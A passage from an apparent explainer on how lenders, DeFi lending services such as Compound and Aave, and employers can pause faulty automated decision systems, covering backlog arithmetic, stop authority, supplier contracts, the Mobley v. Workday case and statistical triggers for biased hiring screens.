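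Underwriters have biases too. Sanjay Malhotra, the RBI's governor, told banks in August 2026 that AI can approve loans that people would have turned down (TechRadar, *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*). If he is right, returning to manual decisions will exclude some applicants whom a sound agent would have accepted. That is a reason to give underwriters written criteria to use while the agent is off, and to review their refusals afterwards along with the agent's.

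Fixed rules are faster than people but cruder. Under stricter emergency rules, an applicant may be refused on Tuesday even though a neighbour with the same income and debts got a loan on Monday. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 30.43% of respondents named inconsistent treatment across channels, such as the website and the branch, as the consumer risk most likely to emerge as AI spreads. Changing the rules during a stop produces the same inconsistency over time. A lender can limit it by letting the rules approve clear cases, refuse only applicants who fail a basic requirement such as minimum age, and pass everyone else to an underwriter.

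Someone also has to test the emergency rules in advance. The US guidance and India's final guidance both exclude simple rule-based software from their definitions of a model, although Mint notes that the RBI still expects proper risk management for such tools where they are material to the business. A lender that tests only what it classes as a model could leave its emergency rules untested.

### How long the lender can manage without the agent

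Suppose the lender's underwriters can decide 500 applications a day. With no other fallback, the queue grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 15,000 applications by the end of day 10, which is 30 days' work for the underwriters. If the agent stays off, anyone who applies after day 10 will wait more than 30 days, past the deadline in Regulation B.

If fixed rules decide 1,200 applications a day, 800 remain for the underwriters, and the queue grows by only 300 a day and reaches the limit of 15,000 on day 50. In general, the queue reaches the limit after 30 × *s* ÷ (*a* − *s*) days, where *a* is the number of applications that reach the underwriters each day and *s* is the number they decide.

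A narrower stop can last longer still. The lender could let the agent keep approving loans and send only its proposed refusals, about 700 a day, to the underwriters. The queue would grow by 200 a day and reach the limit on day 75. This works only if the lender has good reason to trust the approvals, for example because the fault makes the agent underestimate some applicants' income.

| | Underwriters only | Fixed rules decide 1,200 a day | Agent approves, underwriters decide the rest |
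|---|---|---|---|
| Applications reaching underwriters each day | 2,000 | 800 | 700 |
| Daily growth of the queue | 1,500 | 300 | 200 |
| Day after which new applicants wait over 30 days | 10 | 50 | 75 |
| The same, if underwriters work five days in seven | 6.5 | 24 | 31 |
| Day on which notices start to be late | 40 | 80 | 105 |

The late notices appear well after the lender has passed the limit. An application that arrives on day 10 is due for an answer on day 40, so a manager who watches only for missed deadlines would see nothing wrong for almost six weeks. By then, 60,000 applications would be waiting. The length of the queue gives an earlier warning. For this lender, the critical length is 15,000 applications whichever fallback it uses, because the underwriters can clear that many in 30 days.

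The lender can still avoid late notices if it repairs the agent before day 40 and gives it the backlog. But the newly repaired agent would then have to make tens of thousands of decisions within a few days. Testing it first on a sample from the queue, with an underwriter deciding the same files independently, would take a few days and could prevent a second round of wrong refusals.

The calculation assumes that the queue starts empty, every application is complete on arrival, underwriters take applications in order, volumes stay constant, and applications arrive and underwriters work every day. If applications still arrive every day but underwriters don't work every day, as in the fourth row of the table, the limit with fixed rules falls from day 50 to day 24. Harder cases would also shorten the limit, since the rules handle the easy applications and leave the difficult ones to the underwriters.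 Remediation would too, because the lender needs the same underwriters to reconsider the agent's old refusals. If harder cases and remediation cut the underwriters' output from 500 to 400 applications a day, the limit with fixed rules falls from day 50 to day 30. Overtime would extend the limit, as would applicants giving up and going elsewhere, though that would be a poor outcome for the lender.

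A lender can also run the calculation in reverse to plan its staffing. If it expects a repair to take 20 days, it needs enough underwriters to decide 800 applications a day without fixed rules, or 320 a day with them. These figures assume that the underwriters keep working through the queue after the agent returns.

### Who should be able to order the stop

The harm from stopping a lending agent grows the longer the stop lasts. One day without the agent adds 1,500 applications to the queue, all far from their deadline, so even a mistaken stop does little damage if it is short and someone handles urgent payments. As a stop approaches day 10, the lender has to bring in more underwriters, close the application form or accept that notices will go out late. The lender can therefore safely let many people stop the agent, but that later choice needs someone who can commit money and answer to the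 regulator.

The head of consumer lending, as the business owner, knows which customers are waiting and how many files the underwriters can handle, but a stop would hurt her sales targets. The risk function has no such targets, though its staff may not know, for example, that 40 mortgages are due to be paid out on Friday. If they order the stop and later judge whether the agent is fit to return, they may be inclined to defend their first decision.

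Duffus and May favour giving a named individual the authority to take a model offline, because committees tend to stall when speed matters. They want each bank to decide who that person is, what conditions call for a shutdown and who explains the failure to the regulator. They believe few banks have settled all three for their riskiest systems. Their argument is persuasive on accountability but weaker on speed, since one executive may be on a flight when the refusals start going out.

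A lender can combine these arrangements. Any duty manager in lending or risk could order a 24-hour hold on refusals, and neither department could cancel the other's hold. A named executive, with a named deputy, would decide whether to extend or widen it. Validators who had no part in ordering the stop would test the agent before it went back into use.

Duffus and May also point out that a kill switch is no use in practice if managers won't use it because critical work would stop too. An executive who knows that the fallback lasts 50 days can stop the agent on weaker evidence than one whose fallback lasts ten.

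Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that banks should be able to slow a system down, then restrict it, then put a person in the loop, and only then stop it completely. In lending, the restriction might be a maximum loan size. This order makes sense when the fault is small or its extent is known. When nobody knows the extent, as at Knight, the bank should first put a brief hold on all refusals.

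Meghji worries more about a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months without anyone noticing. The authority to stop the model would not prevent this on its own, because the people who hold that authority need monitoring to know when to use it.

In the same article, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, argued that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". Practising on an agent outside live operation, as MuleSoft advises, is less risky, but it wouldn't reveal that underwriters lack access to the agent's half-finished files. A lender could find that out by holding all refusals for a few hours on a quiet morning, when the delay would hardly affect applicants.

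### When a supplier runs the agent

Many banks buy their AI from other companies, in which case the person named in the bank's plan may be unable to switch it off. Suppose a lending agent runs on its supplier's servers, where it receives applications and sends decisions to customers. On Friday evening the bank's head of lending notices a run of wrong refusals and phones the supplier, whose support desk logs a fault for Monday. She has full authority within the bank, but the contract doesn't oblige the supplier to stop the agent when she asks. Duffus and May make the same point about named owners, and add that older software agreements typically don't give the bank the power to order a stop.

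She is better placed if every decision passes through the bank's own loan system before it reaches a customer, because she can hold the refusals there without the supplier's help. The contract still determines whether the bank keeps paying for decisions it doesn't use and whether its underwriters can access the files on the supplier's servers.

Under paragraph 48 of the RBI's draft, contracts should cover technical documentation, audit rights, and continuity and exit arrangements. The paragraph doesn't mention a right to suspend the system. An orderly exit from a supplier may take months, but a faulty lending agent has to stop the same evening. A lender could infer a right to suspend from the draft as a whole, since its principles apply to bought models as well as those built in-house, and paragraph 60 calls for a means of suspension. According to Mint, the final guidance lets lenders adjust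 their contractual requirements when they can't obtain information about a model, but still holds them accountable for the results.

Duffus and May recommend that contracts require suppliers to report incidents promptly, give the bank access to information about the model and its data, notify the bank when they change the model, and pass on complaints that suggest a fault. Passing on complaints is especially useful where the supplier contacts customers directly, as a collection agency does, because the bank may not otherwise hear them. All four terms help a bank recognise that it should stop the system, but none gives it the right to do so. Duffus separately told American Banker that banks need to press their suppliers to provide kill switches.

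A contract that gives the bank a usable stop would need further terms:

- The bank may suspend a named class of decisions, such as refusals of personal loans, at any hour and without first proving a fault.
- The supplier must comply within a stated time and keep someone on duty who can do it.
- The supplier must hand over pending files in a form that underwriters can read, with the date on which each application was complete.
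- The supplier may not restart the suspended decisions until the bank agrees in writing.
- The contract fixes what the bank pays during a suspension.

Suppliers can fairly object that the first term would let a bank suspend the service whenever it wanted to save money. A minimum fee for short suspensions would address this, but it should be low enough that it doesn't affect the head of lending's decision to suspend the agent.

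## Lending contracts whose pause rules are written in code

Compound and Aave, two lending services that run on Ethereum and other blockchains, have their pause rules written in code that anyone can read. A bank, by contrast, has to negotiate with its supplier for the right to suspend a lending agent. Both services are automated, but neither is an AI agent. They apply fixed rules to every account and no employee approves loans, so there are no underwriters to take over as there would be at a bank.

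Depositors put digital currency into a pool and earn interest. Borrowers take loans from the pool after posting collateral, which is other digital currency worth more than the loan. Suppose a borrower posts $150 of ether, Ethereum's currency, and borrows $100. If the value of her ether falls below a set level, say $120, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying her debt and taking collateral at a discount. Liquidation protects depositors because it happens while the collateral still covers the debt. Holders of the service's own token, COMP or AAVE, can change the rules in a governance vote, where voting power depends on the number of tokens held.

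### What Compound's guardian may stop

Compound v2 has a "pause guardian" that can stop parts of the service in an emergency. According to Compound's documentation, the guardian's only power is to disable four functions. Token holders choose the guardian, and a small group holds the role through a shared account.

| Function | What it lets a person do | Can the guardian stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mint | Deposit money or post collateral | Yes |
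| Borrow | Take a loan | Yes |
| Transfer | Move a deposit to another account | Yes |
| Liquidate | Repay someone else's unsafe loan and take collateral | Yes |
| Redeem | Withdraw a deposit | No |
| Repay Borrow | Pay back a loan | No |

This business-level stop also settles what happens to cases in progress. New business ends, while existing customers can still pay off their loans and leave. But posting more collateral counts as a deposit, so while deposits are off, a borrower whose collateral is losing value can protect herself only by repaying.

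A later Compound code release, *Pause Guardian by Market*, let the guardian stop deposits and borrowing in one currency's market without affecting the others.

The guardian can't restart anything. A restart requires a governance vote, which begins when someone with the backing of 25,000 COMP makes a proposal. Two days of review and three days of voting follow. If a majority approves, with at least 400,000 votes in favour, the change can take effect two days later, so even an uncontested restart takes a week.

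Compound created a guardian to shut off faulty functions quickly, according to an audit of its code by the security company OpenZeppelin (2019). Compound's administrators had been able to change the rules at once, but Compound was adding a two-day delay to every change so that customers who disliked one could withdraw first. The delay would also have kept honest administrators from responding quickly to a fault, so the guardian could act without it. The first draft also let the guardian restart functions, but Compound removed that power in response to the audit.

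Compound also moved the block on liquidations to "seize", the step that transfers the collateral. Every liquidation goes through that step, so a block there also guards against faults in other markets' code. Knight lacked a control at the equivalent point, just before its orders reached the exchanges.

OpenZeppelin found one exception to the promise that customers can always leave. If Compound created a further market that used its own deposit tokens as the currency, stopping transfers would also stop withdrawals and repayments in that market. Compound's developers didn't intend to create such a market. Reading the list of functions alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it arises from how two of them interact.

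Other services copied the arrangement, according to Gauntlet's *Guide to Protocol Risk Controls*. Gauntlet advises lending services of this kind on risk.

### The reward error of 2021

Compound also pays depositors and borrowers rewards in COMP. Proposal 62, which set separate reward rates for the two groups, passed by 729,781 votes to 0 and took effect on 29 September 2021. A programming error in the proposal let some users claim far more COMP than Compound owed them.

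The guardian couldn't stop the payments because claiming rewards isn't one of the four functions it can pause. Pausing all four would have halted ordinary lending, which was still working, and left the claims open. Compound Labs, which first developed the service, announced that no deposits or loans were at risk, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

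Within hours a community member submitted Proposal 63, which would have temporarily switched off all rewards, but it still had to go through the full voting process. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) gives the sequence of events. Voters backed the proposal by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have made every claim fail with an error, breaking several outside programs that relied on claiming COMP. For example, if such a program claims a customer's rewards as the first step of a withdrawal, a failed claim can block the withdrawal too.

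Proposal 64 repaired the fault on 8 October, nine days after the fault appeared. The proposal didn't make claims fail, and it let rewards continue for customers who had not used the six affected markets. The community had spent most of the first week on a stop that was too broad to use. If Compound had defined a stop on rewards beforehand, its developers could have found out earlier which programs depended on those rewards.

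Blockworks valued the leaked rewards at over $100 million (*Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*). According to Tally, a platform for governance votes, people initially thought the error could affect at most 280,000 COMP, the amount the contract held. By 14 October, users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, and about 200,000 more were still outstanding. Another 130,000 had remained in the contract, where users could have claimed them wrongly. These figures add up to about 493,000, so more COMP evidently reached the contract after the first estimate. Blocking new supplies of COMP would have limited the loss even while claims stayed open.

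Recovering the excess tokens depended largely on users' goodwill. Proposal 65, which was open for voting on 14 October, would deduct the excess from rewards that users hadn't yet claimed. For users who had already taken too much, it would record what they owed only for bookkeeping. Compound Digest urged those users to return the tokens.

### Aave's freeze, pause and grace period

*Blameless Post Mortem* (2023) explains that a freeze on Aave prevents new deposits and new loans of one currency. A pause also stops repayments, liquidations and additions to collateral. On Aave v2, either the guardian or a governance vote can freeze or unfreeze a currency, according to a proposal by Aave. The guardian can also pause the service and end the pause, whereas Compound v2 requires a vote to end a pause.

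Aave used the stronger stop on 4 November 2023, after someone reported a critical flaw through its bug bounty program. Nobody had exploited the flaw. The guardian paused v2 on Ethereum and restricted some currencies on the newer v3, which runs on several other networks. The v2 pause lasted nine days. The guardian could end it whenever it chose, but this power saved little time because token holders had to approve the repairs, and restarting before then would have exposed the flaw again.

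During the pause neither borrowers nor liquidators could act. Gauntlet's *Aave v2/v3 Security Incident Risk Analysis* (2023) warned that unpaid debts could build up as a result. Suppose the borrower with $150 of ether and a $100 loan is caught in such a pause. If her ether falls to $115, she can't add more, and nobody can liquidate the loan. If it falls to $90, she has little reason to repay, and the pool is $10 short. Halting liquidations spares the borrower a forced sale but shifts the risk of a further fall to the depositors. In this example they lose nothing until ether has dropped by a third, so a short halt is much safer for them than a long one.

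Restarting the service is also risky for the borrower, because at $115 she would face liquidation as soon as it reopened, before she had a chance to add collateral. A proposal on Goverland, a site that publishes governance proposals, gave this as the reason for a grace period. During that period people can use the currency normally, but nobody can carry out a liquidation in which it is the collateral or the debt. The guardian sets the period separately for each currency, according to Aave's *Liquidations Grace Sentinel activation* (2023).

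When v2 reopened on 13 November, the guardian gave users of WETH, a tradable form of ether, about three hours, the period Gauntlet had recommended, to repay or add collateral. Gauntlet's *Grace Sentinel Recommendations* (2023) estimated that an immediate restart would expose about $60,000 of loans to liquidation. Most of the affected accounts had borrowed WETH, so a rise in its price would hurt them. A fairly large rise before the restart would have increased the figure to about $180,000 but left only about $1,000 of new debt not covered by collateral.

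Those sums are small for Aave, so the grace period cost depositors little this time, but three hours could cost them much more after a pause in a falling market. Three hours is also short enough for a borrower to sleep through. *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023* (2023) announced the plan the day before, which gave borrowers time to prepare. Borrowers on v3 had no grace period in 2023, but a later proposal for version 3.1, which Goverland also published, included one.

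### How Compound's rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Compound v2 is no longer the main version. A plan on Goverland (2025) was to wind it down by permanently disabling new deposits and loans while keeping repayment and withdrawal open, which is almost the same scope as the guardian's emergency stop. A later proposal on Goverland refers to the wind-down as having taken place.

Its successor, Compound III, lacks v2's two main safeguards. According to Compound's *Governance*, the newer guardian can stop withdrawals. It can also restart what it has stopped, because it may use the same command to turn each function on or off.

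This affected depositors in November 2025. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals From USDC USDS Markets After Gauntlet Proposal* reports that the token sdeUSD had fallen to $0.86 while the price data Compound used still showed $1.06. A borrower could buy 1,000 of these tokens for $860 and post them as collateral worth $1,060. If the rules let her borrow 85% of that value, she would receive $901. She could then keep a profit of $41 by not repaying the loan, leaving the pool with the tokens.

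On Gauntlet's recommendation, Compound stopped new loans and withdrawals but still allowed repayments, deposits and additions to collateral. Customers of Ledger, a maker of digital wallets, couldn't withdraw money they had placed in two of the markets through a partner. They regained access after a governance proposal took effect on 6 November, according to Ledger's *Earn* (2025).

Depositors had to wait partly because of how Compound III handles loans. According to ChainSecurity's *Compound Comet Audit*, borrowers take out loans by calling the same withdraw function that depositors use to take out their money. The guardian had one switch for that function, so it could not stop new loans without also stopping withdrawals, though a lender would think of these as two separate stops.

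Token holders approved a revision to 17 Compound III markets on networks outside the main Ethereum chain on 16 August 2026, and it took effect two days later. According to WOOF!'s *Update All L2 Comets to the service patch version* (2026), the guardian can now pause dealings in one type of collateral without affecting the rest. It can also deactivate a type of collateral it considers unsafe, and only a governance proposal can reactivate it. This restores part of v2's rule, which made stopping easier than restarting.

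The revision also adds an automatic trigger. If a new loan would take total borrowing above 200% of deposits, the program refuses the loan but still lets depositors withdraw. The proposal doesn't restore v2's general guarantee that the guardian can never block a withdrawal.

### Whether a restart should be harder than a stop

The case for this arrangement is that a wrong stop usually costs less than a wrong restart. Suppose stopping a market costs $100,000 a day in lost business and an attack would take $10 million. If the guardian can restart the market the next day, the stop costs $100,000 and is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1%. If a restart takes a week, the stop costs $700,000 and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 7%. A guardian with a credible warning should stop the market in either case.

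The difference matters more when the possible loss is small. With $1 million at stake, the two thresholds become 10% and 70%, and a guardian who faces a week's closure may reasonably wait for proof. A harder restart works best when the guardian can close one market or one type of collateral, because a narrower stop reduces the losses from waiting for a vote. The August 2026 revision combines a harder restart with narrower stops.

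Even a guardian acting alone may be too slow. After a theft of more than $5.7 billion from the exchange Binance, the attacker deposited 60 million USDT, a digital dollar, on Aave and borrowed about $45 million of ether within three minutes. iProUP's *Golpe a Binance* reports that the guardian imposed a freeze 46 minutes later. Only an automatic trigger could have caught that loan. One example is a temporary hold on unusually large loans against new deposits, which would also delay legitimate customers.

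Keeping withdrawals open can also hurt the depositors who stay. In April 2026 hackers used stolen rsETH tokens as collateral for loans, most of them on Aave. Aave froze the rsETH markets, but depositors worried that the collateral was worthless and withdrew about $9 billion more than others put in, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Biggest DeFi Lender*. Suppose a pool owes depositors $100 million and is $5 million short. If all depositors share the loss equally, each loses 5%. If people holding $60 million of the deposits withdraw in full first, the rest lose 12.5%. A short halt on withdrawals could prevent this, but depositors would have to trust whoever ordered it to lift it.

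OpenZeppelin described how a dishonest guardian could abuse even the limited powers in v2 by borrowing to make a risky bet, then stopping liquidations if the market moved against the bet. Removing the power to stop liquidations would prevent this, but would leave the pool exposed to any fault that let a thief steal through liquidation. OpenZeppelin left Compound to judge which risk was greater, and Compound kept the power.

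A budget on Goverland provides for seven signers behind Compound's guardian, each paid $1,500 a month from October 2025 to the end of 2026. The same group can now cancel governance proposals it considers malicious, according to Tally, although token holders must renew that power periodically. This weakens the separation between stopping and restarting, because a dishonest group could close a market and then cancel the vote to reopen it. Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing* describes two separate guardians at Aave, one that can pause markets and another that can cancel proposals.

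In September 2026 Aave's community was also discussing whether its guardian should be able to freeze a market without immediately publishing the reason. Bitcoinist's *Aave Governance Weighs Emergency Freeze Powers For Active Exploits* gives the argument that a detailed explanation during an attack could help the attackers. That may justify a delay of a few days. But token holders can't judge whether the guardian used its power properly until it publishes its reasons, so the rule should set a deadline.

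## Hiring: pausing automated screening of applicants

Rejected job applicants usually don't know whether software ranked their applications, so they can't warn the employer that the ranking has gone wrong. Experts think this lack of knowledge may be why applicants have brought few lawsuits over such software, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The first lawsuit to challenge such software broadly is *Mobley v. Workday*, which is before a federal court in California.

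### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use for payroll, accounting and recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

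The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a new vacancy. These features score and search, so they do less than an AI agent that carries out a task across several systems.

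Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. The plaintiffs argue that a qualification can stand in for a trait. An employment gap, for example, may reflect an illness, and Judge Rita Lin refused to drop a claim about such indicators, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports.

In 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or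 screened but did not recommend. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action over age, sex, disability and race bias (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). The hearing will settle who may sue together, but no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

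### Who can switch the ranking off

Employers have the most direct control over automated screening. In a 2025 filing, Workday said that customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the features of its recruiting product. Workday says most of its customers have never used the skills-matching feature. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday counted 112 employers in its November filings that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

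Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers, which would suggest that its AI made no difference. But most applications fail under any system, so a useful comparison would need the pass rates of older and younger applicants at each set of employers. The data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday don't include applicants' ages.

Turning off a ranking feature doesn't stop automated rejections. According to Workday's filing, an employer can set a rule to reject everyone who is unwilling to relocate, for example, and the software then sends the rejection e-mails immediately or later, without using AI. Employers can also sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group in one mailing. Like the lender's queued refusals, such a mailing could still go out after the employer disabled Candidate Skills Match, so a pause has to cover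 the e-mails themselves.

Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features and, as the developer, could change or withdraw a feature for all of them. But it says it has no access to customers' job postings or applications, so it wouldn't normally see a run of odd rejections at one employer. Workday may also be reluctant to intervene because of its legal position. It describes itself as a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and halting customers' rejections would make it look more involved in them.

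The information needed to justify a stop is also split between the employer and its supplier. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that in May 2026 the court treated Workday's bias-testing data as privileged and found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controls its customers' applicant data. An employer knows whom it rejected but may never see its supplier's tests. The contract can require the supplier to share them, as with a bank's lending agent.

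A court could stop a screening feature at every employer at once, and the plaintiffs have asked for an order to end the alleged discrimination. But almost four years after Mobley sued, the court is still deciding who belongs in the case. Applicants can't stop the feature themselves, though some local rules let them ask an employer to handle their own application differently.

### What to pause at each step

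Suppose an insurer receives 200 applications a week for jobs in its call centres. Its software scores them, recruiters interview the 60 applicants with the highest scores, and the software rejects the other 140. A recruiter notices that people with long careers are getting strangely low scores, and the insurer decides to pause the automated screening.

| Step | What the insurer pauses | What it keeps running |
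|---|---|---|
| Intake | Any automatic rejection rule that may be faulty | The application form, confirmations and requests for disability accommodations |
| Ranking | The display of scores and sorted lists to recruiters | Storage of the old scores, out of recruiters' sight |
| Rejection | Every automated rejection, including those in the mail queue | Replies to applicants and rejections that a person decided without the score |
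| Interview | New invitations based on the ranking | Interviews already booked, with their reminders |
| Offer | New offers for some of the remaining places | Offers already made, background checks and agreed start dates |

The article *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* uses a similar example, in which a recruiting agent has prepared 500 rejection e-mails after a faulty screening. It suggests holding those e-mails and leaving the rest of the recruitment system on. This is a sensible start, but it isn't enough when applicants compete for a limited number of jobs.

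A job may go to someone else while a rejection is on hold, whereas a lender that holds back a refusal can still grant the loan next week. If the insurer's recruiters keep inviting people from the top of the ranking, an applicant near the bottom loses her chance without being formally rejected. Hiding the ranking from recruiters therefore matters more than holding the rejection e-mails, and the insurer also has to keep some jobs open. With ten places to fill, it might offer six to people it has already interviewed and hold four until recruiters have read the other applications.

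Waiting hurts everyone in the queue. An applicant with another offer may have to answer it by Thursday, and someone out of work may put off other applications because they still hope to get this job. The insurer should write to tell them that a person will read their applications, and by what date. It can keep rejecting people who lack a licence the job legally requires, provided someone has checked that rule, because a quick answer lets them look elsewhere.

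Reading 200 applications a week at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, nearly one recruiter's full working week. An employer receiving 2,000 a week would need nine recruiters, or it would build up a backlog as the lender did.

### When pass rates should trigger a pause

A recruiter's suspicion can trigger a pause, and so can a measurement of how different groups fare, such as the adverse impact ratio. This ratio is one group's pass rate at a given step divided by the pass rate of the most successful group. If 30 of 100 younger applicants and 21 of 100 older ones reach the interview stage, the ratio for older applicants is 21% ÷ 30%, or 0.7.

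US agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under it, they generally count a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group, so applying it to age is an analogy. It is a rule of thumb for deciding where to investigate. A smaller gap can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may mean little when the numbers are small.

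President Trump restricted federal agencies' use of disparate impact in 2025, but Duane Morris' *Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory. Employers therefore still have a legal reason to watch the ratio, as well as a practical one, since a sudden fall may reveal a fault.

Suppose the insurer's software calculates the ratio every Friday and holds all rejections if it is below 0.8. Each week 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and every applicant has a 30% chance of passing. On average 30 people pass from each group, but the numbers vary by chance. In a week when 30 people from group A pass and 23 from group B do, the ratio is 0.77 and the software holds the rejections, although the scoring treats both groups alike.

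The trigger acts when the number who pass in group B minus 0.8 times the number who pass in group A is below zero. This difference averages 30 − 24 = 6, and its standard deviation, a measure of random variation, is about 5.9. Zero is therefore only about one standard deviation below the average, and a false stop occurs in about 15% of weeks. The chance of getting through 12 weeks without a false stop is 0.85¹², or about 14%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

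That calculation covers only harm to group B. The guideline compares each group with the group that does best, so a trigger that follows it closely would also act when group A falls behind. It would wrongly stop the rejections in about 30% of weeks, and almost certainly at least once in 12 weeks.

If a real fault in the scoring lowers group B's chance of passing to 21%, the trigger detects it in about 70% of weeks. Few faults of this size would go undetected for a month, but managers who have seen several false stops may no longer trust a correct one.

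With 1,000 applicants in each group, the average result rises tenfold, from 6 to 60, while the standard deviation only about triples, to 18.6. A false stop then happens only if the result is more than three standard deviations from the average.

| | 100 applicants per group | 1,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false stop, when both groups pass at 30% | 15% | 0.06% |
| Chance of at least one false stop in 12 weeks | 85% | 0.7% |
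| Weeks in which the trigger catches a real gap of 30% against 21% | 70% | 96% |

The same simple trigger works quite well for the larger employer but is nearly useless for the smaller one. Each stop also creates more work for the larger employer, which has ten times as many applications to read by hand. The smaller employer could pool ten weeks of results to reach 1,000 per group, but a fault might then continue for most of that time before it triggered a pause.

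Any such trigger also requires data on which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often collect race and sex through a voluntary form, but fewer ask for age. In the *Mobley* case, the court suggested using graduation year as a rough substitute, which will put people who studied later in life in the wrong age group.

### Tests that allow for repeated checking

Replacing the 0.8 threshold with an ordinary statistical test doesn't solve the problem, because a 5% false alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If the insurer runs a fresh test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks is about 46%.

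*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents tests that an employer can check continuously. In each test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that one group passes more often than the other. If the groups pass at the same rate, the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most one in 20. An employer can therefore check the gambler's money after every applicant and stop the rejections when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false stop however long the monitoring lasts.

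At the insurer, the gambler would stake 20% of her money on each pair of applicants, one from group A and one from group B. If only the applicant from group A passes, the gambler's money grows by 20%. If only the applicant from group B passes, it shrinks by 20%. Otherwise it stays the same. When 30% of each group passes, she has a 21% chance of gaining and a 21% chance of losing on each pair.

When group B's rate drops to 21%, the gambler wins on 23.7% of pairs and loses on 14.7%. Her money then grows by about 1% per pair, so she needs roughly 300 pairs on average to reach $20. That would take about three weeks for the insurer and about two days for an employer with 1,000 applicants per group. The stake is fixed here to keep the arithmetic short, but Chugg and colleagues adjust it as results arrive, because nobody knows the size of the gap beforehand.

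The method is slower than the insurer's weekly ratio, which usually catches the fault on the first Friday, but it won't raise several false alarms a year. Chugg and colleagues tried their tests on three standard datasets from fairness research and extended the tests to cases where the model or the mix of applicants changes over time. This extension matters in hiring because a new advertisement can change who applies from one week to the next.

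This test checks whether the pass rates are equal, so with enough applicants it can flag a gap too small to matter. An employer could instead test whether the ratio is below 0.8 by having the gambler count each pass in group A as 0.8 of a pass. But a true ratio of 0.7 is much closer to 0.8 than to 1, so she would need about 2,000 pairs to reach $20. That would take two weeks for an employer with 1,000 applicants per group a week, and 20 weeks for the insurer.

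An employer of the insurer's size can't have a trigger that is at once fast, rarely wrong and consistent with the four-fifths guideline. When the weekly ratio falls below 0.8, it could run a small check, such as having a recruiter read 20 of that week's rejected applications before the rejection e-mails go out, and order a full pause only when the betting test reaches its limit.

### Whether recruiters would notice

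Many employers rely on their recruiters to spot a biased ranking. Workday says that it designs its tools around human oversight and that customers keep full control of hiring. Two recent experiments suggest that people who see an AI's recommendation are poor at noticing when it is unfair.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

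Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected the decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override an AI, and an instruction to "use your judgment" evidently doesn't provide it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, with and without AI advice. Participants chose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates in 1,526 scenarios. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control how strongly it favoured one race. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, people also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases. Some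 participants followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. This effect was modest compared with that of the advice itself. The participants worked online and had no vacancy to fill, so real recruiters might be more careful, but the European experiment with professionals gives little reason to expect that.

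A recruiter who sees one application at a time can't tell that older applicants pass less often, so someone needs to look at the totals and have the authority to pause the screening. An employer that replaces the software with recruiters should also hide the old scores from them, because recruiters who see the scores may repeat the software's errors.

### Reviewing people already rejected

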